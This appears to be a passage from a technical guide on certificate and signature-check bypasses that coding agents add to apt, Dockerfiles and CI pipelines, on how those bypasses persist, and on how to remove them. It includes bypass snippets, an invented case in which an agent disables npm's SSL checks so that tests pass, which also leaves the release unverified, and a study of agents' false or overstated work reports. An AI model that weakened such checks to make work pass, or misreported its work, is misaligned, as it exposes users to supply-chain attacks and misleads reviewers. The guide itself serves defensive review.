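Suppose the agent needs a package from `packages.example.com` and gets a `NO_PUBKEY` error. It can download the publisher's key over HTTPS and print the fingerprint:

```
curl -fsSL https://packages.example.com/archive-key.asc \
  -o /etc/apt/keyrings/example.asc
gpg --show-keys --with-fingerprint /etc/apt/keyrings/example.asc
```

After comparing the fingerprint with one that the publisher has announced elsewhere, it puts this in `/etc/apt/sources.list.d/example.sources`:

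```
Types: deb
URIs: https://packages.example.com/debian
Suites: stable
Components: main
Signed-By: /etc/apt/keyrings/example.asc
```

With `Signed-By`, apt accepts only this key for this repository. Since version 2.4, apt can also read a key pasted directly into the `Signed-By` field, so removing the source also removes the key.

Even a one-off bypass is risky when the agent is downloading a signing key. If the agent adds `-k` to the curl command to get past a certificate error, an attacker can supply their own key, and apt will accept everything they sign for that source from then on. The key ID in apt's error message is also unsafe to rely on, because it comes from the release file that apt could not verify. Anyone can upload a key to a public keyserver, so if the file is forged, an agent that fetches whatever ID the error contains may install the forger's key.

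### Why a key for all sources is too broad

Older instructions put the key in `/etc/apt/trusted.gpg.d/` or add it with `apt-key`. This clears the error and leaves signature checks on, but apt then accepts the key for every source without a `Signed-By` option. In *Facilitating external repositories* (2019), a Debian mailing-list discussion, Timo Weingärtner warns that the owner of such a key can impersonate Debian's official repositories in default setups. The owner, or anyone who steals the key, would still need to intercept network traffic or control a mirror.

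Newer installations often set `Signed-By` on the default sources too, which prevents this impersonation. But apt still accepts the broad key for other sources without the option, even after somebody deletes the repository the key came with.

Debian's advice is inconsistent. On the Debian Wiki, *Instructions for using a third-party repository* forbids putting a third-party key in that directory, but *All about secure apt* still shows a command that copies a key there. The second page notes that Debian 13 removed `apt-key`, so an agent that follows old examples may get a new error on a current system.

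`Signed-By` doesn't make an untrustworthy publisher safe to install from. Ubuntu's *Third party repository usage* explains that apt provides no security boundary between publishers, and a malicious package can change apt's settings or add keys while it installs. Ubuntu also recommends giving the repository a low priority so that its packages don't replace official ones by mistake, but this doesn't make an untrustworthy publisher safe either.

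### The same choices in dnf, yum and apk

dnf, and its predecessor yum, install packages on Fedora and Red Hat systems. They normally check a signature on each package, and `gpgcheck=0` turns this off. In a repository's `.repo` file it covers that repository, and in dnf's main settings file it covers every repository that doesn't set its own value. The one-command form is `--nogpgcheck`. Certificate verification has a setting in the same places, `sslverify=0`, or `--setopt=sslverify=0` for one command.

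Turning off certificate verification is usually riskier in dnf than in apt, because dnf doesn't check a signature on the package list unless `repo_gpgcheck` is on. Someone impersonating the repository can't alter a signed package but can offer an old one with a known vulnerability. The proper fix for a missing key is to name it in the repository's `gpgkey` line. With `-y`, dnf imports that key without a confirmation prompt, so the agent needs to check its fingerprint beforehand.

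Alpine Linux's apk uses a signed package index, much as apt does. Its `--allow-untrusted` flag lets a single command install packages with a missing or unknown signature. The flag usually becomes persistent when an agent writes it into a script or Dockerfile. The fix is to add the repository's key to `/etc/apk/keys/`. apk accepts every key in that directory for all repositories and has no equivalent of apt's `Signed-By`, so the added key is trusted more broadly than it would be in apt.

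## Bypasses built into container images

A container image packages the files and settings from which a machine starts containers. Most images are built from a Dockerfile, a text file of instructions that a program such as Docker carries out in order. The build doesn't read the developer's own npm settings, so an agent that gets a certificate error during the build usually deals with it in the Dockerfile. Several one-line bypasses will make the build pass. Some apply only during the install, while others persist in every container started from the image and every image built on it.

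### What each instruction leaves behind

The `FROM` instruction names the base image. Each `RUN` instruction executes a command in the image built so far, and Docker saves the files that changed as a new layer. The finished image consists of these layers and a configuration record that includes the default command, the default user and the environment variables.

A change lasts if it ends up in a file, such as one added by `COPY`, or in the image's configuration record. A variable that a command sets inside `RUN` disappears when that shell exits. `ENV` stores a variable in the record, so every later instruction in the same stage and every container gets it. `ARG` passes a variable to later `RUN` commands, but containers don't receive it.

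Docker's *Building best practices* shows that a later `RUN unset` does not remove a variable set with `ENV`. Its example Dockerfile sets `ADMIN_USER` with `ENV`, then runs `unset ADMIN_USER`. A container started from the image still prints the value, because `unset` affected only the shell for that `RUN`. If a single `RUN` sets, uses and unsets the variable instead, the container prints nothing. An agent that tries to remove an `ENV` bypass with `RUN unset NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED` therefore leaves it in place.

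Deleting a settings file in a later `RUN` ends the bypass, because npm no longer finds the file. But the earlier layer still contains it, as the hosting company Railway warns in its advice on secrets. If the file was an `.npmrc` with a login token, anyone who can download the image can recover the token.

### Five ways to write one npm bypass

Each of these turns off `strict-ssl` for an install:

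```
# On the command itself
RUN npm ci --strict-ssl=false

# As a build argument
ARG npm_config_strict_ssl=false
RUN npm ci

# As an environment variable
ENV npm_config_strict_ssl=false
RUN npm ci

# In a settings file that npm writes
RUN npm config set strict-ssl false
RUN npm ci

# In a settings file from the project folder
COPY .npmrc ./
RUN npm ci
```

`ARG` and `ENV` work here because npm treats any variable whose name starts with `npm_config_` as a setting.

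| Bypass | Later build steps | The running container | Images built from this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag or variable inside one `RUN` | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| `ARG` | Affected in this stage and in stages based on it | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| `ENV` | Affected in this stage and in stages based on it | Affected | Affected |
| `RUN npm config set` | Affected when the same user runs npm | Affected when the same user runs npm | Affected when the same user runs npm |
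| `COPY .npmrc` into the project folder | Affected when npm runs in that folder | Affected when npm runs in that folder | Affected when npm runs in that folder |

The packages themselves remain in the image in all five cases.

For a variable that only the build needs, Docker recommends either setting it for a single command or using `ARG`. Setting it for a single command is better for a bypass, because an `ARG` applies to every later `RUN` in the stage. A build argument can also become permanent by accident. Docker's *Build variables* shows how to make an environment variable configurable by declaring an `ARG` and copying it into an `ENV` of the same name. An agent that does this for `strict-ssl` stores the bypass in the image.

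`ENV` overrides more than the other forms do. Environment variables override npm's settings files, so a project's own `strict-ssl=true` has no effect in an image with this line. Passing a build argument doesn't help either, because `ENV` always overrides an `ARG` of the same name. To turn verification back on, an image built on this one needs `ENV npm_config_strict_ssl=true` in its own Dockerfile.

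If a base image sets `GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY`, changing its value in a later Dockerfile doesn't restore verification, because git skips verification whenever the variable is set. A Dockerfile also has no instruction that removes an inherited variable. Until somebody fixes the base image, every `RUN` or container start command that uses git has to start with `unset GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY`.

If a Dockerfile turns off certificate verification with `npm config set`, whether it stays off depends on which user runs npm. Builds run as root unless the Dockerfile or its base image specifies another user, so the setting usually goes into `/root/.npmrc`. Many images later switch to a less privileged user, and npm then reads a different file and verifies certificates again. With `--global`, the setting applies to all users.

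`COPY` takes files from the build context, normally the project folder, or from another stage or image. A developer's personal `.npmrc` is normally in none of these places, so it usually gets into the image only if somebody first copies it into the project folder, and any login token in it comes along. More often, the file is the project's own and arrives with `COPY . .`, which copies the whole folder. Many Dockerfiles do this after the install:

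```
COPY package*.json ./
RUN npm ci
COPY . .
```

If a Dockerfile installs npm packages before copying in an `.npmrc` that turns off certificate verification, npm still verifies certificates during the install, and the bypass enters the image afterwards. Behind an inspecting proxy, the install fails even though the project's settings seem to allow it, and an agent may respond by copying `.npmrc` earlier.

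If a build needs the login token in a personal `.npmrc`, Docker can lend the file to one command:

`RUN --mount=type=secret,id=npmrc,target=/root/.npmrc npm ci`

The image then contains neither the token nor the setting. But if the file contains `strict-ssl=false`, the install is still unverified and the token is still at risk.

### When a multi-stage build drops the setting

A Dockerfile can have several `FROM` lines, each of which starts a new stage. Typically, one stage installs packages and compiles the application, and the last stage copies in only the result:

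```
FROM node:24 AS build
ENV npm_config_strict_ssl=false
WORKDIR /app
COPY package*.json ./
RUN npm ci
COPY . .
RUN npm run build

FROM node:24-slim
COPY --from=build /app/dist /app/dist
CMD ["node", "/app/dist/server.js"]
```

The final image doesn't have the `strict-ssl` setting, because the second `FROM` starts without the first stage's variables and files. But the code in `dist` may include packages that npm downloaded without verification.

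The setting stays in the final image if the final stage builds on the stage that contains it. In an example from Docker's page on build variables, the `build` and `production` stages both start from `base`, and each runs its own `npm ci`. Behind an inspecting proxy, both installs would fail. An agent that adds the `ENV` line to `build` fixes one install and then gets the same error from the other. Moving the line to `base` fixes both but also puts the bypass in the production image.

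A broad copy such as `COPY --from=build /app /app` can also bring a settings file into the final image, since it includes any `.npmrc` in that folder. Teams sometimes publish the build stage as a separate image for tests or development, and that image contains everything the final one leaves out.

### Build-time installs and run-time connections

Docker describes an image as a snapshot taken when it was built. If npm installs packages without verification during the build, an attacker on the network can tamper with them only then. But an altered package will run in every container started from that image, including those on well-protected networks. Turning verification back on doesn't remove the package, and only rebuilding the image can replace it.

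`ENV npm_config_strict_ssl=false` usually has little effect after the build, because most production containers start Node directly and never run npm. It matters more in a container that downloads a tool with `npx` each time it starts, or in a development container where people and agents regularly install packages.

`ENV NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` turns off certificate verification for Node programs that install scripts start during the build, and for the application itself when the container runs. An agent may have added the line to get past an office proxy, but the application now makes unverified connections from the production network, where that proxy may not exist.

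In a container, Node.js prints its warning about `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED` to a log that people may rarely read, and it prints no warning if the image also sets `NODE_NO_WARNINGS=1`. Only the value `0` disables the application's default check, so an operator can restore it by starting the container with `--env NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=1`. This works without waiting for a new image, but the packages still need a rebuild.

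### One line in a base image

Suppose an agent adds `ENV npm_config_strict_ssl=false` to the base image for a company's Node services. With illustrative figures, the effect over three months is:

12 services × 10 builds a day × 90 days = 10,800 affected builds

None of the 12 Dockerfiles contains the setting. Each starts with a line such as `FROM registry.example.com/node-base:24`, so someone reviewing a service's repository sees no sign of it. The number of unverified installs could be lower than 10,800, because a build can reuse an earlier install's result, or higher if a Dockerfile runs npm more than once. A complete lock file would still protect the packages it lists.

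A flag on one command in the base image would skip verification only when the base is rebuilt. If the base installs a tool with `npm install -g --strict-ssl=false` and the team rebuilds it once a week, there are about 13 unverified installs in 90 days. Each installed copy goes into a week of service builds, 840 in this example. The attacker has far fewer opportunities, but one success would still reach all 12 services.

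If the base image sets `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0`, running time matters more than the number of builds. Twelve services that each run for 90 days spend a total of 1,080 days with the application's certificate checks weakened.

A base image can also hold instructions that run only when Docker builds another image from it. `ONBUILD RUN npm config set strict-ssl false` in the base image's Dockerfile runs at the start of each child image's build, immediately after `FROM`. Docker doesn't pass the instruction on to images built from the child, but they still inherit the settings file it wrote, because that file is part of the child image.

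Public base images can have enormous reach. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) ranks images on Docker Hub, the main public registry, by their own downloads plus those of images that inherit their layers. The small Linux image `alpine` had 11.8 billion downloads of its own and about 71 billion more through images built on it. There is no reason to think `alpine` contains a bypass, and its maintainers would probably notice one quickly. A company's internal base image has a much smaller reach, but fewer people inspect it.

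Kapelinski and colleagues found at least one misconfiguration in 98.0% of the 52,895 images they scanned. Their checks cover matters such as whether a container runs as root, so this figure doesn't estimate how many images have a bypass. The same limitation applies to the 99% that *Closing the Gap* (Hösl, Hofmann and Stöckle, 2026) reports for 11,470 Dockerfiles at one industrial company. The security scanner in that study also read the Dockerfiles without building the images, so it would have missed a bypass inherited from a base image.

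### After somebody fixes the base image

Removing the bypass from the base image's Dockerfile doesn't change child images that already exist. They still contain the old base's layers and variables, and so do the containers running from them. Someone has to rebuild and publish the base image, then any intermediate images, then the service images, and finally replace the running containers.

Rebuilding a child doesn't always bring in the new base. If the Dockerfile names the base by a tag, such as `node-base:24`, Docker may use a copy it downloaded earlier. The `--pull` option makes it check for a newer one. `--no-cache` sounds more thorough, but it only repeats the build steps and doesn't fetch a new base, so Docker recommends using both for a completely fresh build:

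`docker build --pull --no-cache -t my-service .`

If the Dockerfile names the base image by its digest, a hash of the image's contents, even this command keeps the old base. Pinning a digest protects against unexpected changes, including malicious ones, but it also means the build won't get the fix until somebody updates the digest.

In the example, services that build ten times a day could have the fix within hours. Services that nobody has touched for a year are a bigger problem, and they are common. At the company that Hösl and colleagues studied, the median Dockerfile had gone 838 days without a revision. An old Dockerfile can still produce an up-to-date image if it uses a tag and somebody rebuilds it regularly, but many images don't meet both conditions. Hösl and colleagues cite research by Opdebeeck and others, who found that 70% of child images used a parent more than five months out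 of date.

Removing the bypass from the base image can also prompt new ones. Once the image verifies certificates again, every service build behind the proxy will fail unless it has the company's CA certificate. The agents working on those services might then each add a bypass to their own Dockerfile. The team should therefore supply the CA certificate in the same release that removes the original bypass.

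### Supplying the company's CA to a build

Suppose an agent left this Dockerfile behind:

```
FROM node:24-slim
WORKDIR /app
ENV NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0
ENV npm_config_strict_ssl=false
COPY . .
RUN npm ci --omit=dev
CMD ["node", "src/server.js"]
```

If only the build goes through the inspecting proxy, the corrected version is:

```
# syntax=docker/dockerfile:1
FROM node:24-slim
WORKDIR /app
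COPY package.json package-lock.json ./
RUN --mount=type=bind,source=company-ca.crt,target=/tmp/company-ca.crt \
    NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS=/tmp/company-ca.crt npm ci --omit=dev
COPY src ./src
CMD ["node", "src/server.js"]
```

The `--mount` option makes the CA file available only to that one command, and the variable applies only there too. npm verifies the proxy's certificate, and the finished image doesn't trust the company's CA. Copying only `src` keeps the CA file and any stray `.npmrc` out of the image. Listing the CA file in `.dockerignore` would exclude it from the build context, and the mount would fail.

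A CA file mounted for one command can remain trusted after that command finishes. *Step 3*, a guide from the engineering software company Ansys, mounts the proxy's CA in the same way but then runs `update-ca-certificates`, which adds it to the image's own trust store. Later build steps then trust the proxy, as intended, but so does the finished container unless a later stage starts from a clean image.

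Updating the system's certificate store may not fix npm's certificate errors. According to Nextstrain's *CA certificate trust stores*, Node installed from a Linux distribution's packages typically uses the system store, while Node from nodejs.org uses its bundled list. The same instructions for adding a CA can therefore work in a Debian image with Debian's Node and fail in the official `node` image. Setting `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` works in both.

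The CA should stay in the final image if the running application needs it, either because its traffic goes through the inspecting proxy or because it connects to internal services whose certificates the company signs. For a Node application, these lines are enough if they come before the install:

```
COPY company-ca.crt /usr/local/share/company-ca.crt
ENV NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS=/usr/local/share/company-ca.crt
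```

The persistence of `ENV` is useful here because child images inherit the fix. Adding the two lines to the example's base image would cover all 12 services. Programs other than Node would need the CA in the system's certificate store.

The CA should not stay in an image that the company ships to customers or runs where neither the proxy nor internal services are involved. It has no benefit there and would expose the application if someone stole the CA's private key. For this reason, Docker advises consulting the security team before putting a proxy's CA in production containers. A service shipped to customers can use the company's base image for its build stage and a public image for its final stage.

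If an image runs both inside and outside the company, an operator can mount the CA file and set `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` when starting the container, which keeps the company's CA out of the image. However, every deployment then has to do this correctly. Docker's guide to the Zscaler proxy recommends installing the CA during the build instead, because the result is consistent and easier to audit. It also shows how to download the CA file with `ADD --checksum`, which stops the build if the file doesn't match a hash in the Dockerfile. The hash is useful only if it came from a reliable source, such as the IT department.

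### Downloading the images themselves

All of this assumes that the base image is genuine. The Docker daemon, a background program on the host, normally downloads it using the host's trust settings instead of the container's. Ansys' *Using Docker with TLS-Inspecting Proxy Servers* therefore treats the host, the daemon and the image build as separate places that each need the proxy's CA. If the build fails at `FROM` with `x509: certificate signed by unknown authority`, changing npm's settings in the Dockerfile will not help.

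An agent with administrator rights can get past that error by adding the registry to the daemon's settings file, `/etc/docker/daemon.json`:

```
{
  "insecure-registries": ["registry.example.com:5000"]
}
```

After a restart, the daemon still tries HTTPS first for this registry but ignores an invalid certificate. If HTTPS isn't available, it falls back to plain HTTP, according to a copy of Docker's documentation hosted by CNCFStack. An attacker between the daemon and the registry can therefore remove the encryption by blocking the HTTPS connection. McGowan warns in *Add HTTP fallback to all insecure registries*, a note on a code change, that this fallback is unsafe except for registries on the local machine.

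The setting applies to uploads and downloads by everyone who uses that daemon, and it leaves no trace in the Dockerfile or the finished image. Tenable's *2.4 Do not use insecure registries* points out that Docker commands then give no error, so people may keep using an insecure registry indefinitely without learning of the danger. The setting also accepts a range of network addresses, which can cover registries that nobody meant to include.

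The potential damage is greater than with an unverified npm install, because someone impersonating the registry can replace the whole base image, including its trust store, its copy of npm and any setting meant to keep verification on. Later builds may verify every package correctly and still produce a compromised image. If the registry requires a login, the impostor can also collect the password.

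A digest in the `FROM` line gives good protection against a substituted image, provided the digest came from a trustworthy source. Docker compares what it downloads with the digest and rejects a mismatch, much as npm does with a hash in a lock file. With a tag, the registry decides which image the name refers to, so someone impersonating the registry can supply a different image.

An administrator can fix this by saving the registry's CA certificate on the host as `/etc/docker/certs.d/registry.example.com:5000/ca.crt`, which makes Docker trust that CA for this one registry. Servers that run containerd without the Docker daemon can use a similar directory, `/etc/containerd/certs.d`, if their configuration points to it. According to documentation hosted by Google, containerd also accepts CA files named in Docker's style there when the registry has no `hosts.toml` file. Once the certificate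 is in place, the administrator can remove the `insecure-registries` entry, restart the daemon and download the base images again, because images downloaded while verification was off stay on the machine until someone replaces them.

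## Bypasses in CI pipelines

A CI pipeline builds and tests a project whenever its code changes, and often publishes the finished software. It runs on an unattended machine called a runner, so a warning in the log can go unread for months. Many pipelines also hold the tokens for publishing releases, which other people then install, perhaps on machines where every check is on.

Attackers already target pipelines to steal those tokens. In 2025, an attacker moved the version tags of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a widely used pipeline component, to a commit containing malicious code. Every pipeline that referred to the component by tag ran that code on its next run, and secrets leaked from thousands of repositories, as Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*. The attack didn't need an install bypass, but a package altered during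 an unverified install would also run inside the pipeline, often with access to the same secrets. The damage depends on which secrets the pipeline holds. GitHub's *Compromised runners* advises never giving a workflow a personal SSH key, because the key gives access to every repository its owner can use.

### From one command to a whole organisation

GitHub Actions, the pipeline system built into GitHub, reads workflow files from a repository's `.github/workflows/` folder. A workflow consists of jobs, and each job is a list of steps that run in order on one runner. A step either runs a shell command or calls an action, a reusable component that often comes from another repository.

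The narrowest bypass is a flag in one step, such as `npm ci --strict-ssl=false`. On a laptop this would be a one-off, but in a workflow file it runs again with every build. A variable can cover more:

```
env:
  npm_config_strict_ssl: "false"         # all jobs in this workflow
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    env:
      npm_config_strict_ssl: "false"     # all steps in this job
    steps:
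      - run: npm ci
        env:
          npm_config_strict_ssl: "false" # this step only
```

When a variable has different values at different levels, the value at the most specific level applies, according to GitHub's *Environment Variables*. A publishing step can therefore set `strict-ssl` back to `true` while it stays off in the rest of the workflow. The step has to run `unset` on `GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY` instead of changing its value.

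A variable that a step sets with `export` is gone when the next step starts its own shell. An agent that runs into this can write the variable to a file whose path is in `GITHUB_ENV`:

`echo "npm_config_strict_ssl=false" >> "$GITHUB_ENV"`

In GitHub Actions, a step can write a variable that turns off verification to the `GITHUB_ENV` file, and every later step in the job then receives it. The line that does this is harder to find than an `env` entry, because it may be in a script that the workflow calls. An action can write to the same file, so an action that an agent has edited could turn off verification for later steps in other people's jobs.

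Companies often have many projects call one reusable workflow. GitHub's *Reusable workflows* explains that variables set at the top of the calling workflow don't reach the called one, so an agent that adds a bypass to its own project this way will see the shared part fail as before. If it has write access, it may then edit the shared file. Projects that refer to the shared workflow by branch pick up the bypass on their next run, and later the fix, while those that refer to it by commit ID keep the version they chose. Even after somebody fixes the branch, re-running only the failed jobs uses the commit from the first attempt, which still has the bypass, whereas "re-run all jobs" uses the fixed version.

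GitHub and GitLab also let people store variables outside the repository. On GitHub, a repository or organisation variable has no effect until a workflow refers to it, so the reference is visible in the workflow file. GitLab CI passes project and group variables to jobs automatically, and according to GitLab's *CI/CD variables*, they take precedence over anything set in `.gitlab-ci.yml`, the project's pipeline file. If a group variable sets `npm_config_strict_ssl` to `false`, npm stops verifying certificates in every project in that group, even if a project's pipeline file sets the same variable to `true`. To override the group variable, a project needs its own project variable or a flag on the npm command.

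Setting a project variable on GitLab requires the Maintainer role, and setting a group variable requires the Owner role. An agent using the access token of someone with the required role could set the variable through GitLab's API, and no commit would record the change. GitLab can also restrict a variable to protected branches and tags, which are usually the ones a team releases from. A bypass stored in a restricted variable would turn verification off for releases but leave it on in the pipelines developers look at every day.

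The same features can also distribute the fix. GitLab saves the value of a "file" type variable to a temporary file and gives the job the file's path. A group variable of this type, named `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` and containing the company's CA certificate, makes npm and other Node programs accept the proxy in every project in the group.

| Where the bypass is | What it affects | Where a person can find it |
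|---|---|---|
| Flag on one command | That command, in every run | The workflow file |
| `env` on a step, job or workflow | All commands at that level | The workflow file |
| Line written to `GITHUB_ENV` | Later steps in the same job | The workflow file, or a script or action it calls |
| Reusable workflow | Every project that calls it | The shared repository |
| GitLab project or group variable | All jobs in the project, or in all the group's projects | The settings page |
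| Settings file on a permanent runner | All later jobs that run there as the same user | The runner's disk |

### Discarded and permanent runners

GitHub starts a new virtual machine for each runner it hosts, except for the smallest type, which is a container on a shared machine. If a job on one of these virtual machines runs `git config --global http.sslVerify false`, the setting is lost when the machine is deleted. GitHub's machines are also outside the company's network, so a bypass copied from a laptop behind an inspecting proxy may work around a problem the runner doesn't have.

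Companies that need access to internal systems usually host their own runners, which may not give each job a clean environment. GitLab's simplest option is the shell executor, which runs jobs directly on the host. On a Linux machine with the standard packages, GitLab's *The Shell executor* says, all jobs run as the same user, normally `gitlab-runner`. The git command above then writes to that user's `.gitconfig`, and the next job reads that file even if the job belongs to another project.

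The second project's team has changed nothing, and nothing in its repository explains why git no longer verifies certificates. Removing the command from the first project doesn't restore verification, because the file it wrote is still on the machine. If the second project comes to depend on the setting, its pipeline will fail with an unfamiliar certificate error when somebody eventually replaces the machine, and an agent asked to fix it may add a new bypass.

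Automatic cleaning probably won't remove a bypass saved in user-level settings. GitLab's *Security for self-managed runners* describes an option that cleans the build directory after each job, and GitHub's *Variables reference* describes a temporary folder that the runner empties before and after each job. Git, npm and pip keep user-level settings in the home directory, which is normally outside both.

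GitHub recommends ephemeral runners for companies that start and stop runners automatically. GitHub deregisters such a runner after one job, but its *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* leaves wiping the machine to the owner's automation. If that automation re-registers the machine without wiping it, the old `.gitconfig` will still be there for the next job.

Running each job in a container solves most of the problem, because deleting the container also deletes the user's files. But images stay on the host, including any it downloaded while `insecure-registries` was in effect. Under GitLab's `if-not-present` pull policy, a runner keeps using such an image without contacting the registry. The `always` policy makes the runner contact the registry every time.

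### What a cache keeps

Pipelines install the same packages repeatedly, so most cache them. A typical pipeline saves a folder of packages at the end of a job under a name derived from the lock file, and restores it when a later job derives the same name. Removing a bypass from the workflow doesn't change the lock file, so the next build restores the packages saved while verification was off.

Whether an altered file gets through depends on what is in the folder. pip keeps the responses it downloads and, according to pip's *Caching*, reuses an unexpired one instead of downloading the file again. An impostor server sets the expiry date in the response header, so it can choose a distant one. But once verification is back on, the hash in the download link comes from the real PyPI, and pip should reject the altered file because it doesn't match that hash. A private index that supplies no hashes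 doesn't give this protection.

pip was once more careful here. In a 2020 issue reposted by Lightrun, a user reports that pip downloads `requests` again every time if its host is on the trusted list, and uses the cached copy otherwise. One reply traces the rule against caching such downloads to version 6, which still accepted insecure sources with a warning, so that they could poison the cache anyway. pip had dropped the rule by version 20.3.4.

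Packages that pip builds from source are riskier. pip stores the resulting file, called a wheel, and reuses it in later installs. With local hashes on, pip checks such a wheel only against the hash of the source it was built from. If the source was genuine but an altered build tool, fetched during the bypass, added something to the wheel, the check still passes.

npm files its cached archives by hash, so its cache supplies an altered one only if the lock file picked up that archive's hash during the bypass. The weakest arrangement is to cache packages already installed, such as a Python environment. pip reports that the requirement is already satisfied and checks nothing. `npm ci` avoids this because it deletes the `node_modules` folder and installs everything again.

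On a shell runner, pip's cache is in the home directory of the user that all projects share, so one project's unverified download is available to the others. The *Security Considerations* page for CacheControl, the library pip uses for caching, warns against sharing a cache between users and says the library assumes the storage is secure. `pip cache purge` is needed to empty the cache, because `pip cache remove requests` deletes only wheels and leaves the downloaded responses. The copy saved by the CI service must also be deleted, or the next job will restore it.

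### From an agent's commit to a release

An invented company publishes a JavaScript library on npm from its own runner. On Monday the IT department puts the runner's network behind an inspecting proxy. That afternoon `npm ci` stops with `SELF_SIGNED_CERT_IN_CHAIN`, and a developer asks an agent to get the tests passing. The agent adds the two lines under `env` (the listing omits the npm login):

```
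on:
  pull_request:
  push:
    tags: ["v*"]
env:
  npm_config_strict_ssl: "false"
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: self-hosted
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm test
  release:
    if: github.ref_type == 'tag'
    needs: test
    runs-on: self-hosted
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npx --yes example-bundler src/index.js dist/
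      - run: npm publish
```

The agent's pull request runs only the `test` job, which passes, and a colleague merges it. Three weeks later, somebody pushes the tag `v2.4.0`, which starts the `release` job. That job has the variable too, because the agent set it for the whole workflow.

The lock file still protects the libraries that `npm ci` installs. It doesn't cover the bundler, the program that assembles the files for publication, because `npx` fetches the newest version without a recorded hash. An attacker posing as the proxy could supply an altered bundler that writes anything into `dist/`. The last step then publishes the result and sends the publishing token over a connection that npm hasn't verified either. The release is probably fine if the traffic goes through the company's proxy and the proxy checks npm's certificate, but nobody can tell from the pipeline whether that happened.

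| Person | What they see | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developer who asked the agent | A failed run, then a passing one | Reading the change or the agent's report |
| Reviewer | Two added lines and a green tick | Knowing what `strict_ssl` does, and that the lines also cover `release` |
| Person who pushes the tag | A successful release | Expanding a step's details in the log, where GitHub lists its variables |
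| User of the library | A valid hash and a valid registry signature | Opening the workflow file at the release's commit |

The fix replaces one workflow setting with another. IT puts the CA file on the runner, and the workflow sets `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` to the file's path instead of setting `npm_config_strict_ssl`. This is also safer if the company later moves these jobs to GitHub's runners. The CA file won't be there, so Node will print a warning and keep verifying against its usual list of CAs. The bypass would leave verification off on the new machines, even though they have no proxy that requires it.

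The green tick on the agent's pull request is very little evidence about the install. GitHub runs the pull request's own version of the workflow file, so verification was already off when the test job ran. The tick is still good evidence that the library's tests pass, although that was not in doubt on Monday.

Developers have handled failing pipelines better than this example suggests. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on 20 Java projects whose pipelines ran code-checking tools. When such a tool broke the build, developers quickly fixed the problem rather than disabling the warning. However, those problems were in their own code, which they could repair themselves, whereas someone else usually has to supply a missing company CA.

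The same paper suggests how long the agent's two lines might stay. Across more than 267,000 workflow histories, people updated a workflow file every 159 days on average, though this figure is rough because changes often come in bursts. About three-quarters of the updates contained a single change, so whoever next edits the file may have no reason to read the rest of it. Rostami Mazrae and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that AI coding tools had altered how often people change these files, but their data ends in August 2025 and agents have become much more common since.

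### What build provenance leaves out

A careful user might look for build provenance, a signed record of which repository, commit and workflow produced a file and which service ran the build. npm and PyPI both accept these records, which make it much harder for someone with a stolen token to pass off a package published from their own machine as the project's normal release.

In the example, the provenance for version 2.4.0 would be valid and every statement in it true. The company's workflow did build the package from the tagged commit. But the provenance wouldn't show whether npm verified the server that supplied the bundler. The widely used SLSA format has a field for listing a build's inputs with their hashes, but build services don't have to fill it in completely. Even a complete list would simply contain the altered bundler's hash, which could be very useful for finding the affected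 releases once somebody knows the hash is bad.

Provenance identifies the commit, so a user who opens the workflow file at that commit can find the line the agent added. If the bypass were a GitLab group variable or a line in the runner's `.gitconfig`, the commit would not show it.

### Old branches keep the old workflow

Many projects maintain several versions at once, each on its own release branch. When somebody pushes to one of these branches, GitHub uses that branch's copy of the workflow file. If the company in the example created `release/2.x` after the agent's change, deleting the two lines from the main branch leaves them in `release/2.x`, where they still apply to every later 2.x release.

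Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens with other security weaknesses in workflows. They ran zizmor, a program that looks for known weaknesses, before and after each of 1,903,191 changes to workflow files in 24,238 public projects. They counted a change as a security fix if it removed at least one weakness and added none, which left 69,865 fixes. In June 2026 they checked whether each fix had reached the project's release branches, which they identified by name.

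| State of the release branch | Branches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness still present | 224,392 | 47.3% |
| Weakness absent | 78,907 | 16.6% |
| No such workflow file | 171,191 | 36.1% |

Among branches that have the workflow file, 74.0% still had the weakness. Backporting, which means carrying a fix over to an older branch, was rare. Of the 78,907 branches without the weakness, more than half lost it on the same day as the main branch, most likely through an automatic merge. Only 19,476 received the fix separately and more than a day later, with a median delay of 243 days.

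The weakness is also common in active release branches. In a random sample of 600 branches, Ma and colleagues found it in 46.5% of those with a commit in the previous six months. Many release branches are abandoned, and an old workflow that never runs is harmless, but abandonment alone doesn't explain the result. Maintainers' replies suggest that it does partly. Of the 176 reports the team sent, maintainers confirmed 44 and declined 62, in 34 cases because they had no plans to maintain the branch. A few projects with very many branches also make up a disproportionate share of the totals, including one with 2,971 branches that lacked a fix. Counted by project, 29.6% had at least one release branch that a fix had not reached.

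These figures show that fixing the main branch often leaves other branches unfixed. They don't measure how many old branches contain an install bypass, because none of the weaknesses in the results is a disabled certificate check. A bypass may be easier to remove than most of the weaknesses in the study. On 60.5% of the unfixed branches, the place where the fix belonged no longer existed because the jobs or steps had changed. An `env` entry at the top of a workflow is easy to find even if everything below it is different. A variable in GitLab's project settings is even easier to remove, since deleting it once removes it from all branches.

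## Reviewing an agent's change and removing a bypass already in place

An agent's report of a working install and passing tests may be true even though certificate verification is switched off. To find out whether it is off, a reviewer has to check the settings in the repository, then those outside it, and compare both with the report.

### How far to rely on the agent's report

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against records of the preceding work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). They also collected 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. Most of these (69%) overstated success, for instance by announcing a fix without evidence in the records that it worked.

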